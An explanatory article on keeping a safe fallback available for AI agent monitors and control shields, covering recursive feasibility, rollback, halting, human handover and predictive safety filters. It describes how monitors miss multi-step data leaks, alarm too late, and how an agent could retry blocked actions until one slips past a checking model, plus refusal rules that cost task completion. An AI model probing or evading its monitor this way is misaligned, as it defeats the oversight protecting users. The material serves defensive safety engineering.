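# Ensuring an AI oversight system always retains a safe fallback action

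## How a monitor can run out of safe actions

An AI agent acts on its surroundings step by step. It takes an action, such as editing a file, placing an order or steering a vehicle, then observes what changed and picks its next action. A common safeguard is a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks each action the agent proposes before it takes effect. If the monitor rejects an action, it has to be replaced by a fallback, which can be a single action or a short plan. The monitor, the fallback and the rule for switching from the agent to the fallback together form a shield, which control engineers also call a safety filter.

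Often the fallback is just a refusal. Pandya, Bland and colleagues observe in *From Refusal to Recovery* that most guardrails for agents based on large language models detect an unsafe action and block it, with no policy for what to do next. Refusing is enough when a user asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, but a car will hit an obstacle if the agent driving it refuses to steer away.

A shield can fail because its monitor misses the danger or because no action that avoids the harm remains. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a monitor for long tasks, gives an example of the first failure. An agent finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each operation looks routine, but the last one exposes confidential data. A monitor that judges each action on its own will probably miss this, even though refusing to create the link would still prevent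 the leak. The second failure occurs when a car is travelling at high speed a few metres from a wall. Any monitor would detect the danger, but no steering command would prevent the crash.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the last moment when recovery is possible and the moment a monitor raises an alarm, using simulated robot manipulation. The study saved the robot's full state at regular intervals during each attempt, then reran the rest of the attempt many times from each saved state with different responses. One robot policy failed 66 attempts. Only 14 of these included a saved state from which the robot had at least an even chance of success, by a cautious estimate, if it simply carried on. When the robot could also run a short recovery script (freeze, let go of any object, draw back, try again), the number rose to 34, and the last recoverable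 moment came at a median of step 64 out of 220. One of the monitors flagged 88% of the 66 failures, but on average at step 133.

Failure in this experiment means running out of time, which is less serious than causing harm. An alarm at a random moment would also come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures, so the late alarms partly reflect how early recovery became impossible. Still, a monitor can correctly flag most failures but have no useful action left to trigger. How much it can still do depends on which fallback the designer supplied.

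### A shopping cart with five removals

An agent can also eliminate its own safe options, without outside interference and without taking any step that looks wrong. Pandya and colleagues simulated a shopping site on which an agent must bring a cart within a 50-dollar budget before checkout. In the run they illustrate, the cart holds seven items, which cost 23.95, 14.47, 34.00, 68.50, 209.99, 101.99 and 16.99 dollars, or 469.89 in total. The agent can remove at most five of them, one per step, and then the order goes through. Harm occurs only if the total is above 50 dollars at checkout, because an over-budget cart costs the user nothing before then.

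The three cheapest items together cost 55.41, which is over budget, so the agent has to use all five removals and finish with two items that fit. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven items, four fit the budget: 14.47 + 16.99 (31.46), 14.47 + 23.95 (38.42), 16.99 + 23.95 (40.94) and 14.47 + 34.00 (48.47). Pandya and colleagues describe the task as removing five of the largest items, which is a little stricter than necessary.

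The table follows an agent without a shield, Meta's small language model Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns give the number of affordable pairs still in the cart and the lowest total the agent could still reach at checkout.

| Step | Item removed | Cart total | Removals left | Affordable pairs | Lowest total in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 469.89 | 5 | 4 | 31.46 |
| 1 | 68.50 | 401.39 | 4 | 4 | 31.46 |
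| 2 | 23.95 | 377.44 | 3 | 2 | 31.46 |
| 3 | 14.47 | 362.97 | 2 | 0 | 50.99 |
| 4 | 34.00 | 328.97 | 1 | 0 | 118.98 |
| 5 | 209.99 | 118.98 | 0 | 0 | 118.98 |

The cart total falls at every step, so a monitor that tracks the total registers steady progress. After the third removal, the cart holds items priced at 34.00, 209.99, 101.99 and 16.99, and the agent can remove only two more before checkout. Removing the two most expensive items leaves a total of 50.99, which is 99 cents over the limit. No sequence of actions is safe from this point, so even a perfect monitor that first intervened here could not prevent the violation.

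The last column would not have given much warning either. The lowest total in reach stays at 31.46 through the first two removals, then exceeds the budget after the third. A monitor could not predict this by extrapolating from the earlier totals, so it has to test the third removal before the agent carries it out.

Removing the 14.47 item can be safe. ReGuard, the shield that Pandya and colleagues trained for this task, removed that item first. This left only one affordable pair (23.95 and 16.99), and ReGuard then removed the other four items and checked out at 40.94. Whether the removal is safe depends on what else is in the cart, so a list of forbidden actions cannot catch the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers also tried as a guardrail, reached the same final pair but kept more options open. It removed the most expensive items first, and before its last removal the cart held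 23.95, 14.47 and 16.99, so removing any one of them would have met the budget. ReGuard's lack of alternatives does not affect the result in a simulation where nothing unexpected happens, but a sudden ten-dollar price rise on either item in its pair would have left it unable to meet the budget.

### Feasible states, the safe set and recursive feasibility

A system's state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In the cart example, it includes the items and the number of removals left. The prompt in the appendix of *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) therefore gives the agent both the total price and the actions remaining. The four items left after the third removal would pose no difficulty if three removals were still available.

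A state is feasible if at least one permitted action meets all the safety limits. For a shield that plans several steps ahead, at least one whole plan must meet them, so whether a state is feasible can depend on how far ahead the shield plans. After the third removal, a monitor that checks a single step finds the state feasible, because the agent can still remove an item and the budget does not apply until checkout, but a monitor that plans both remaining steps finds no acceptable plan.

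The safe set contains the states from which some way of acting avoids harm from then on, whether or not the monitor can foresee that harm. The first three carts in the table are inside the set and the last three are outside it, although none of the six breaks the budget rule until checkout. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that meeting the limits now does not guarantee meeting them later, because some states within the limits lead to a violation whatever the controller does.

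Recursive feasibility means that if the current state is feasible, that is, if the shield has at least one acceptable action, then every later state will be feasible too. This property depends on both the shield and its environment.

In symbols, let xₖ be the state at step k and uₖ the action carried out at that step. Let wₖ be the disturbance, meaning anything that moves the state and that the shield does not choose, such as a price change or a gust of wind. Schoellig and colleagues write the system as

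xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ).

Let F be the set of harmful states, and let a policy be a rule that picks an action in each state. Leaving disturbances aside for a moment, the safe set is

S = { x₀ : some policy keeps xₖ outside F for every k ≥ 0 }.

Pandya and colleagues use this definition but define the set over the agent's internal representation of the world, because a language model can access the world only through text. They add a decoder that maps the representation back to a real state.

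For feasibility the number of planned steps, n, has to appear. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, defines the feasible set along these lines:

Xₙ = { x₀ : some permitted actions u₀, …, uₙ₋₁ meet all limits over the next n steps }.

Recursive feasibility then requires, for every k,

if xₖ is in Xₙ, then xₖ₊₁ is in Xₙ,

where xₖ₊₁ is the state that results from the action the shield actually carries out. With disturbances, the implication has to hold for every wₖ that can occur.

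The cart run breaks this condition for a shield that plans two steps. Before the third removal, checkout is three steps away, so the state is in X₂. After it, checkout is within two steps and no plan works, so the state is outside X₂. A shield that planned three steps would have rejected the third removal, because both affordable pairs left at that point include the 14.47 item. It would still have failed against an agent that first removed 14.47 and then 23.95, which leaves no affordable pair with three removals still to go. Planning further ahead only moves the point of failure unless the plan reaches checkout. A shield needs a rule that allows an action only if a safe fallback will still exist afterward.

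### Why control theorists met the problem first

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method for steering a system within limits. At each step the controller measures the current state and uses a model of the system to compute the best sequence of actions for the next few steps that breaks no limit. It carries out only the first action, then measures the new state and plans again. Stochastic MPC models the disturbances as random. Grüne traces the idea of MPC to a 1963 paper by Propoi. Other researchers reinvented it several times in the 1960s, and it became useful in the 1970s in chemical plants, whose processes were slow enough for the computers of the time.

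Recursive feasibility is an unavoidable question for a controller of this kind because the controller solves a new planning problem at every step, starting from the state its own previous action produced. If no plan from that state stays within the limits, the computation returns no answer and the plant receives no command. This failure shows up as soon as an engineer runs the controller. For that reason, Grüne lists recursive feasibility beside stability and performance as one of the three properties to establish for any MPC scheme, and *Oops! I cannot do it again* (2012) covers how to test for it.

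The lecture notes *Recursive feasibility* give a small example of a controller that runs out of plans within its limits. The state is two numbers, roughly a position and a speed, and both must stay between −1 and 1. The controller plans three steps ahead and can change the speed by at most 0.25 per step. It starts at position −1 with speed 1. Under full braking, the next three positions are −0.10, 0.55 and 0.95, so a plan within the limits exists, and the controller carries out its first step. The next plan must also cover a fourth position, which is 1.10 even under full braking, so the optimiser finds no solution. If the controller can instead brake by 0.3 per step, full braking brings the position to 0.74 after three steps and 0.72 after four, and the controller in the notes always finds a plan within the limits.

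In the failed run, the model was exact and there was no disturbance, but the breach lay one step beyond the end of the first plan. The notes also compute the safe set for the weaker brakes, which control theorists call the maximal control invariant set. It covers an area of about 2.59, while the states that meet the limits cover 4. From roughly a third of the states that meet the limits, therefore, no choice of control can prevent a later breach. The starting state is just outside the safe set, since the highest safe speed at position −1 is 0.975.

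### Three kinds of disturbance

Disturbances make it harder to keep a safe action available, because an action that leaves only one safe option may leave none once the environment changes. The strength of a shield's guarantee depends on the kind of disturbance it faces. Suppose that prices in the cart example can change before checkout.

If the disturbance is bounded, say a rise of at most three dollars in the final total, the shield can aim for 47 dollars instead of 50, and a large enough margin of this kind guarantees recursive feasibility. If the disturbance is random and has no bound, some price rise will eventually exceed any margin, so the shield can offer only a probability. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene, 2025) argues that it also needs a way to proceed from a state that is already infeasible,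 just as a driver with a puncture has to fix the tyre however unlikely the puncture was. If the disturbance is adversarial, for instance a seller who watches the cart and raises the price of whichever item the agent means to keep, probabilities are no longer informative, and the fallback has to work even after the worst move the adversary can make.

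## Choosing a fallback that is itself safe

A fallback is an action too, so it can cause harm of its own. Designers mostly choose among six: refusing the proposed action, halting the agent, restoring an earlier state, compensating for what the agent has already done, switching to a simple routine that engineers verified in advance, and handing the case to a person. None of them is safe from every state. In the notation used for the safe set, a fallback b has a set of its own:

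S_b = { x₀ : following b from x₀ keeps xₖ outside F for every k ≥ 0 }.

This set lies inside the safe set S, because following b is one way of acting, but it can be much smaller than S. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 55 metres to stop. If a lorry is standing 40 metres ahead and the next lane is free, the car can still steer around it, so the state is in S, but the car will crash if its shield can only brake.

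| Fallback | Safe only if | Time it takes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action | Doing nothing is harmless for now | Almost none | A job stays half done, or the agent tries another route to the same harm |
| Halt | The system is safe at rest and stays safe | Milliseconds for a program, the stopping distance for a vehicle | Other people or systems needed it to keep going |
| Restore an earlier state | The shield controls everything that changed and has the old values | Seconds to hours | Old values are missing, or effects have spread elsewhere |
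| Compensate | A counteracting step exists and the other party accepts it | Minutes to days | Fees, refusals, people who have already acted on the mistake |
| Verified routine | The current state is among those the engineers checked | Milliseconds to switch | The real system differs from the model they used |
| Hand over to a person | The situation stays safe while the person is reached and decides | Minutes or more | Nobody is free |

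### Which actions an agent can take back

Whether refusing, restoring or compensating will work depends on what the agent's actions leave behind. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes:

- Actions with no effect on the outside world, such as reading a file or querying a database, need no undoing. Zhai and colleagues call them idempotent, although programmers also use that word for actions such as deleting a file, where only the repeat has no effect.
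- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it again.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a second action can bring about an acceptable state. The agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of data that has no backup.

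The classification was designed for users who change their instructions while an agent is working, but a monitor that discovers a mistake late is in the same position. If the mistake was compensable, someone has to compensate for it, and even a better planner or language model cannot avoid this. If it was irreversible, the harm cannot be undone. Zhai and colleagues prove both claims, but the proof follows directly from the definitions, so the result is only as reliable as the labels a designer gives each tool.

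Rollback can't undo a payment or a sent message because it can only overwrite records that the shield controls. The money is in someone else's account, and the recipient has read the message. Restoring the agent's database to a copy made before the payment can make things worse, because it deletes the record of the payment and the agent may then pay again.

Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that have no effect or are reversible. The ratio is easy to compute before the agent starts, but it does not account for how often the agent uses each tool or how much damage each can do. An agent with nineteen harmless tools and one payment tool scores 0.95, even though a single call to the payment tool could empty the account.

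A monitor can also use these classes to decide which actions to refuse. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes one that blocks any state-changing call without a good enough way to undo it. For each tool, a person writes down what would undo it and assigns a weight w between 0 and 1 for confidence in that entry. An exact inverse scores w. An inverse that works only under some condition, such as a booking that is free to cancel for a day, scores w while the condition holds and 0 afterwards. A compensable action scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss is also set by hand. Irreversible actions and anything that reaches an outside party score 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the monitor refuses anything below 0.80. With full confidence (w = 1), a compensable action with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.9 and passes, while one with a loss of 0.3 scores 0.7 and is refused.

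Kang and colleagues tested the rule on simulated customer service with six language models in three domains. Average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The rule helped most on airline bookings, where four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18. In retail, gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Reward measures whether the agent completed the task correctly, so these results reflect the tasks lost to refusals more than the harm that refusals prevented. But they suggest that a blanket ban on irreversible actions would make many agents useless, since ordinary work includes sending messages and taking payments.

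### How often rollback exists, and why it fails

Rollback is rare in research on long-running agents, although databases and version-control systems have long been able to restore earlier states. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that carry memories, permissions and commitments from one session to the next. Only 27 of these works, about 6%, offer any rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. The 27 include three different abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues conclude that the last of these is rarer still. The survey covers a selection of research and doesn't measure what share of commercial products have rollback, but a designer should not expect to find it ready-made.

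Restoration often fails even inside the agent's own software, where no outside party is involved. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model write modifications to an agent's settings, tools and supporting software for 600 tasks, then tested whether the agent could undo each modification from a range of starting states. Of the 478 modifications that worked, 197 (41%) failed the recovery test.

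Undoing a change is difficult because the new state usually does not contain the old one. If a modification raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, the system can restore the 30 only if it saved that value beforehand. If the setting did not exist before, undoing the change means deleting it. Conventional rounds of repair by the model fixed none of the 197 failures. The larger obstacle was the limited set of undo commands. A reference program with privileged access to the original states could recover 48 cases with the first set of commands, and 191 after Sah and colleagues added commands for files, network sockets, event listeners and the order of software layers. A designer who wants rollback as a fallback therefore has to decide in advance what to save and supply undo commands for everything the agent can change.

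*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested restoration on agents that click through ordinary applications. Its system, TaskVM, labels each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows the user which steps it would replay or restore and flags the effects it cannot compensate for automatically. TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials. Two comparison agents failed every trial, 3 for one and 5 for the other, because neither had a restore command. These samples are very small, but a purpose-built tool that failed in 2 of 6 trials is not yet reliable enough to serve as a last resort.

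For compensable actions, TaskVM uses the saga, a pattern from database research that divides a long job into steps and pairs each with one that counteracts it. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the counteracting steps for the third, second and first. These are new actions, and they may not work because circumstances can change in the meantime. A hotel can refuse a refund, and a correction may arrive after the recipient has acted on the first email. Compensation suits damaging but tolerable mistakes, and a shield should not rely on it when the action's immediate effect is the harm to be prevented.

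### When halting does harm

Whether halting works depends on what the agent is doing when it is halted. Halting has the best reputation of the six fallbacks, and some safety arguments rely on it. For example, Baheri and Wei's certificate for tool-using agents assumes that halting always works.

Suppose an agent transfers 500 dollars between accounts at two banks, and the monitor halts it after the withdrawal but before the deposit. If both accounts were in a single database, the database could group the two changes into one transaction and undo the withdrawal if the deposit never happened. Two separate banks don't share a transaction, so the monitor has to either reverse the withdrawal or let the agent finish, and letting it finish may well be safer.

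A halt can also harm people who depend on a service. If an agent assigns ambulances to emergency calls, stopping it leaves callers waiting unless another dispatcher takes over immediately. A halt also can't undo what the agent has already done. When a user pauses TaskVM and changes the instructions, the system discards any action the agent was still preparing under the old ones, but Yang and colleagues do not claim that the system reverses actions the agent has already sent.

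*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a shield for self-driving software and gives figures on what happens when braking is the only fallback. The researchers tested the shield on simulated routes with unusual hazards. The table shows the results for one driving model as they added parts of the shield.

| Configuration | Collisions per route | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
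| Check on each planned path, braking as the only fallback | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| The same, with better detection of objects | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| The same, with recovery manoeuvres such as reversing or passing an obstacle | 0.145 | 83.4% |

Checking each path and braking when none was acceptable prevented most collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded, because a car whose only fallback is braking can get stuck behind an obstacle until time runs out. Recovery manoeuvres got more cars moving again but led to nearly three times as many collisions as braking with the same object detection. When the shield chose its manoeuvres at random, collisions rose to 0.210 per route and success fell to 73.0%, slightly worse than braking alone, so a larger choice of fallbacks is useful only if the shield can choose well among them.

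The simulation counts a stalled car as a failed route. On a real street, a stalled car can also block traffic, so developers give driverless cars a fallback that pulls them over to the side of the road. That fallback caused a serious injury in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over with the woman still underneath. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

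In this case, remaining stationary was the safer fallback. Cruise's software had both options available but chose the wrong one because it had misclassified the situation. This is a general weakness of shields with several fallbacks, because the sensors that failed to prevent the emergency often also supply the information for choosing the response.

### A person as a fallback with limited capacity

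Handing over to a person makes sense when the monitor cannot judge a case, but a person takes minutes and can handle only one case at a time. Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each escalate one case an hour, and each case takes 5 minutes to review. The reviews would take 1,000 minutes of work every hour, which would require about 17 people working without a break.

Seventeen people would therefore be just enough if cases arrived at regular intervals, but they don't. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (cases arrive at random and independently, and handling times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 5 minutes), about nine in ten cases would wait with 17 people, and the average wait would be about 14 minutes. With 20 people, the average wait would be about 30 seconds. With 16, the queue would grow without limit.

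These calculations fail when one fault affects every agent. If a payment provider changes its interface and all 200 agents escalate in the same minute, 17 people need about an hour to clear the queue. Starting on every case within 5 minutes would take 100 people, and no company keeps that many on standby. It is better to group the 200 cases by their shared cause and let a person decide once for all of them, though a mistaken approval would then apply to all 200.

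Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this limit in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power failure affected about 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Stopping to ask was reasonable for each car on its own, and would have caused little trouble on a normal day.

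Handing control to a person is never a complete fallback, because something else has to keep the situation safe until the person responds. The designer needs to know how long it can do so. A parked robot can wait all night, but a drone can hover only until its battery runs low.

### Putting fallbacks in order

Because each fallback fails in different circumstances, a shield can try several in turn. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a ladder of four steps for a robot whose shield has rejected every action on offer:

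1. Stop safely, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in which the robot may operate.
2. Recover by reversing along the recent path to the last state in which an acceptable action existed.
3. Replan with more candidate actions, a wider variety of them and a shorter planning horizon.
4. Escalate to a human who can operate the robot remotely, and record what happened for later analysis.

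The robot is to try these steps in order until one succeeds. This makes more sense if success means that the robot has an acceptable action again. If stopping itself counted as success, the robot would stay stopped forever, because that first step is supposed to be always available. Stopping gives the slower steps time to work, and it is also the state in which the robot waits if nobody answers the call for help, so the whole sequence depends on it.

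To keep the stop available, the shield checks every proposed action for immediate collisions and also checks that the robot could still complete the braking manoeuvre after executing the next part of its plan. Zhong and colleagues identify this second check as the recursive-feasibility condition that makes the ladder work. A robot moving towards a wall will therefore fail the check while it still has room to stop.

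The guarantee depends on a model of the robot and its surroundings. It can fail if the robot carries a heavier load than the model assumes, if its sensors miss a transparent obstacle, or if a person steps into its path after the check. Braking distance also differs between robots, so engineers have to verify the stop again for each new type.

In 600 simulated episodes per configuration, robots without a shield collided in 18% of episodes. A simple geometric check one step ahead reduced this to 11%, and the full shield reduced it to 4%. The full shield checks stopping distance, joint limits, stability and other conditions, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the stopping-distance check alone. The full shield also left robots stuck more often (17% of episodes, against 12% without a shield). When Zhong and colleagues added a learned model to choose among the acceptable actions, the share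 of stuck robots fell to 9% and collisions to 3%, and the robots needed the ladder less often.

*AutoAgent0* has a similar sequence but a weaker last step. If its shield rejects every path from the driving model, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) proposes a recovery manoeuvre, and the shield checks the resulting path before the car follows it. If a limited number of attempts fail, the car brakes. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that this braking does not have to pass the check and carries less assurance than a verified path. No earlier step ensures that braking will still avoid a collision when the car needs it. The check compares a score with a threshold and covers only a limited time ahead, so even a path that passes isn't proven to be free of collisions.

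A slow component can safely propose recoveries if a fast one is already keeping the system safe. The model used in the main experiments took a median of 4.7 seconds to answer a recovery request, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 65 metres in that time. The simulator was paused during the wait, so the results do not show that the method would protect a moving car. In Zhong and colleagues' framework, a full decision takes about 0.6 seconds on the robot's own computer, but the shield's check takes 14 milliseconds and does not wait for the learned model.

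The order of the steps has to suit the task. A robot arm can usually stop first and assess the situation afterwards. An agent halfway through a bank transfer should first complete or reverse it, then refuse new work, and only then wait for a person. A service that others depend on might switch to a read-only mode. Like the robot's braking manoeuvre, this mode is a verified routine that does little enough for engineers to check it thoroughly.

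### Legal and company rules on stopping

European law recognises that stopping is not always safe. The European Commission's *Article 14* covers AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Point 4(e) requires that human overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Point 4(d) requires that they also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Both apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article does not define a safe state, so a provider has to work out what one would be for its own system. A button that only cuts the power would not satisfy the wording if the system is dangerous without power.

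These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Many software agents will fall outside the high-risk category, which leaves the choice of fallback to their developers.

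One example is the automatic approval mode that Anthropic introduced in March 2026 for its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, a second model checks proposed actions in place of the user. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user has to decide. Without this limit, the agent could keep trying until it found a harmful action that the second model failed to recognise. If the agent is running unattended, there is no user to ask, so the program terminates and leaves any half-finished file edits or database changes in place.

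## Allowing an action only if the fallback survives it

To keep a fallback available, a shield can check each proposed action in advance and permit it only if a complete fallback plan would still exist in every state the action may lead to. A complete plan avoids harm along the way and ends in a state where the system can safely stay, such as a car at rest or a drone on the ground. In the shopping-cart example, a shield with this rule blocks any removal that would put every affordable pair out of reach.

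### The rule and its proof

Let W be the set of disturbances that can occur in one step. Let Ω be a final safe set, meaning a set of harmless states with a known controller that keeps the system inside Ω whatever disturbance from W occurs. A fallback plan of at most N steps is valid from state x if, for every sequence of disturbances from W, it keeps the system outside the harmful set F and ends in Ω. If R is the set of states from which a valid plan exists, the admission rule is

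permit action u in state x only if f(x, u, w) is in R for every w in W.

The simplest way to apply the rule is to look for a single valid plan that starts with the proposed action. If the shield finds one, it lets the agent act and stores the rest of the plan.

A shield that starts with a valid plan then always has one. The proof is by induction. Suppose the shield holds a valid plan at step k. There are three cases:

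- The proposed action passes, so the shield has found a valid plan that starts with it. That plan works for every disturbance in W, so its remaining steps are valid from whichever state xₖ₊₁ the action produces.
- The proposed action fails, and the shield carries out the first step of its stored plan instead. The remaining steps are valid from xₖ₊₁ for the same reason.
- The proposed action fails and the stored plan has no steps left. The system is then in Ω, and the controller of Ω keeps it there, so an empty plan is still valid.

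In each case, the shield has a valid plan at step k + 1 and the system has avoided F. The state therefore never leaves R, a property called recursive feasibility.

This argument does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions. The agent can be badly trained or even trying to cause harm, as long as every action has to pass through the shield.

The final safe set prevents the failure in the lecture-notes example, where the controller's plans could end in states from which it could no longer brake in time. But R is usually smaller than the safe set S, so the shield will also reject some harmless actions because the safe way out takes more than N steps or ends in a state the designer did not include in Ω.

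### What the guarantee assumes

For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², the brakes respond 0.5 s after the command, and the shield checks the car every 0.1 s. The fallback is to brake to a stop.

Once the brakes respond, stopping takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m. The delay adds 20 × 0.5 = 10 m. If the shield lets the car continue, it cannot intervene until the next check, and by then the car has covered another 20 × 0.1 = 2 m. The shield therefore lets the car continue only if at least 52 m are clear.

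When the obstacle is 51 m away, the shield brakes at once and the car stops 1 m short of it. If the shield waited for one more check, the car would hit the obstacle at about 11 km/h. A monitor that checked only whether the car could still stop would have let it continue, because the car can still stop within 51 m.

The required distance depends on the proposed action and on everything the shield assumes about the car and the road:

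| Situation | Clear distance needed to continue |
|---|---|
| As described | 52.0 m |
| The agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² until the next check | 52.9 m |
| Up to 0.3 s can pass between checks | 56.0 m |
| A pedestrian ahead may walk towards the car at up to 1.5 m/s | 58.9 m |
| The road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² | 62.0 m |

The first assumption is that the model is correct, because the proof covers only a car that brakes as modelled. If the road is wet but the shield still assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s², it may not brake until 50 m are left, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 32 km/h.

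The second is a bound on disturbances, such as the pedestrian's top speed. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, point out that an unexpected disturbance can push a system into a state with no valid plan. They add a second optimisation that always has a solution. It looks for the plan that breaks the limits least and steers the system back towards states where valid plans exist. This helps the system recover, but it may break the limits in the meantime.

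The third is a final safe set in which the system can stay. A stopped car is safe only if the traffic behind it can stop too. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2022) gives the condition for systems with linear dynamics and bounded disturbances: from any state in the set, one step under the set's own controller must lead to a state in the set, whatever the disturbance. Suppose xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ + wₖ, disturbances are at most 0.1 in size, and the controller applies u = −0.7x. The next state is then 0.5x + w, so every state between −0.2 and 0.2 leads to another state in that range. The range can serve as Ω if it contains no harmful states and the controller is allowed actions of up to 0.14 in size.

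Such a set is much harder to find for a robot in an unfamiliar building, because it depends on where the walls and people are. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) identifies constructing a valid final set while the robot is running as the main challenge for this kind of planning.

The fourth assumption is that the computation finishes in time, which the stored plan makes easier to satisfy. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, notes that a check that runs out of time can report failure, because the shield can then use its fallback. A slow computer therefore makes the shield more restrictive but not less safe, as long as the shield enforces the deadline and can carry out the fallback without waiting for the search.

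### Searching for a plan at every step

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, turned this idea into an algorithm for machines controlled by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At every step, their predictive safety filter works as follows:

1. It measures the current state and receives the agent's proposed action.
2. It searches for a plan of N steps that stays within all limits and ends in the final safe set. Among these plans, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the agent's proposal, and carries out that first action. If some plan starts with the proposal itself, the agent's action goes through unchanged.
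3. If there is no such plan, it continues the last plan it found. In practice it repeats the search with one step fewer each time, and the unused part of the old plan guarantees that a solution exists.
4. When the old plan has no steps left, the system is in the final safe set, and the filter applies that set's controller.

The filter keeps looking for a new N-step plan throughout, so the agent regains control as soon as one exists.

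The filter needs the old plan to fall back on in step 3 because the full search for a new plan can fail. The old plan ends in the final safe set. If the set's controller keeps the system there, as the definition of Ω requires, the search never fails, because the filter can drop the old plan's first action and append one action of the final controller to obtain a new N-step plan. But the 2018 filter allows a weaker final set, from which the controller keeps the system within the limits but not necessarily in the set. The extended plan may then end outside the set.

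If the model is only approximately right, the real system drifts away from the plan. The filter compensates by planning within tighter limits, and the further ahead it plans, the tighter they become. Each limit shrinks by a fraction εᵢ at i steps ahead, where

εᵢ = ε (1 − √ρⁱ) / (1 − √ρ).

Here ε is the reduction for the first step, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback can correct a deviation. In their pendulum experiment, Wabersich and Zeilinger used ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and plans of 20 steps. The limits therefore shrink by 2% one step ahead, and the safe set at the end of the plan shrinks by about 38%.

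The task was to swing a pendulum from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) without ever passing 185° or −60°. In the final safe set, the pendulum was within 30° of hanging and moving at no more than 30° per second, so the motor could switch off. The filter therefore allowed an upward swing only while it could still bring the pendulum back down within the limits. After eight attempts, about 30 seconds of experience, the agent had learned to reach the top without breaking a limit, though it did break the limits when it acted without the filter. The filter also intervened less often as the model became more accurate.

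Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for any chosen tightening of the limits, the filter can tolerate some level of model error, with the probability the designer has set for the error bound. The theorem does not give that level as a number, so they suggest finding it by simulation, lowering the permitted error until no simulated run breaks the tightened limits. These simulations provide evidence that the chosen level is safe, but they do not prove it.

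The amount of tightening also depends on how well the plan corrects for disturbances as they occur. Earlier filters used a correction rule that engineers fixed in advance. Leeman and colleagues instead optimise the rule along with the plan at every step. This gives a larger set of states with valid plans and changes the agent's actions less, but it takes more computation and works only for linear systems. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) extends the induction argument to models learned by neural networks, provided that the prediction's uncertainty at the end of the plan also stays below a fixed level.

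### Simulating one fixed fallback

Searching for a plan can be slow when the dynamics are complicated. Bastani's model predictive shielding avoids this search by testing a single fallback policy. The shield simulates the agent's proposed action, then simulates the fallback policy from the resulting state for up to N steps. If the fallback policy reaches the final safe set without leaving the safe states, the shield allows the agent's action. Otherwise, it applies the fallback policy to the current state. The same induction proof applies, with the fallback policy replacing the stored plan.

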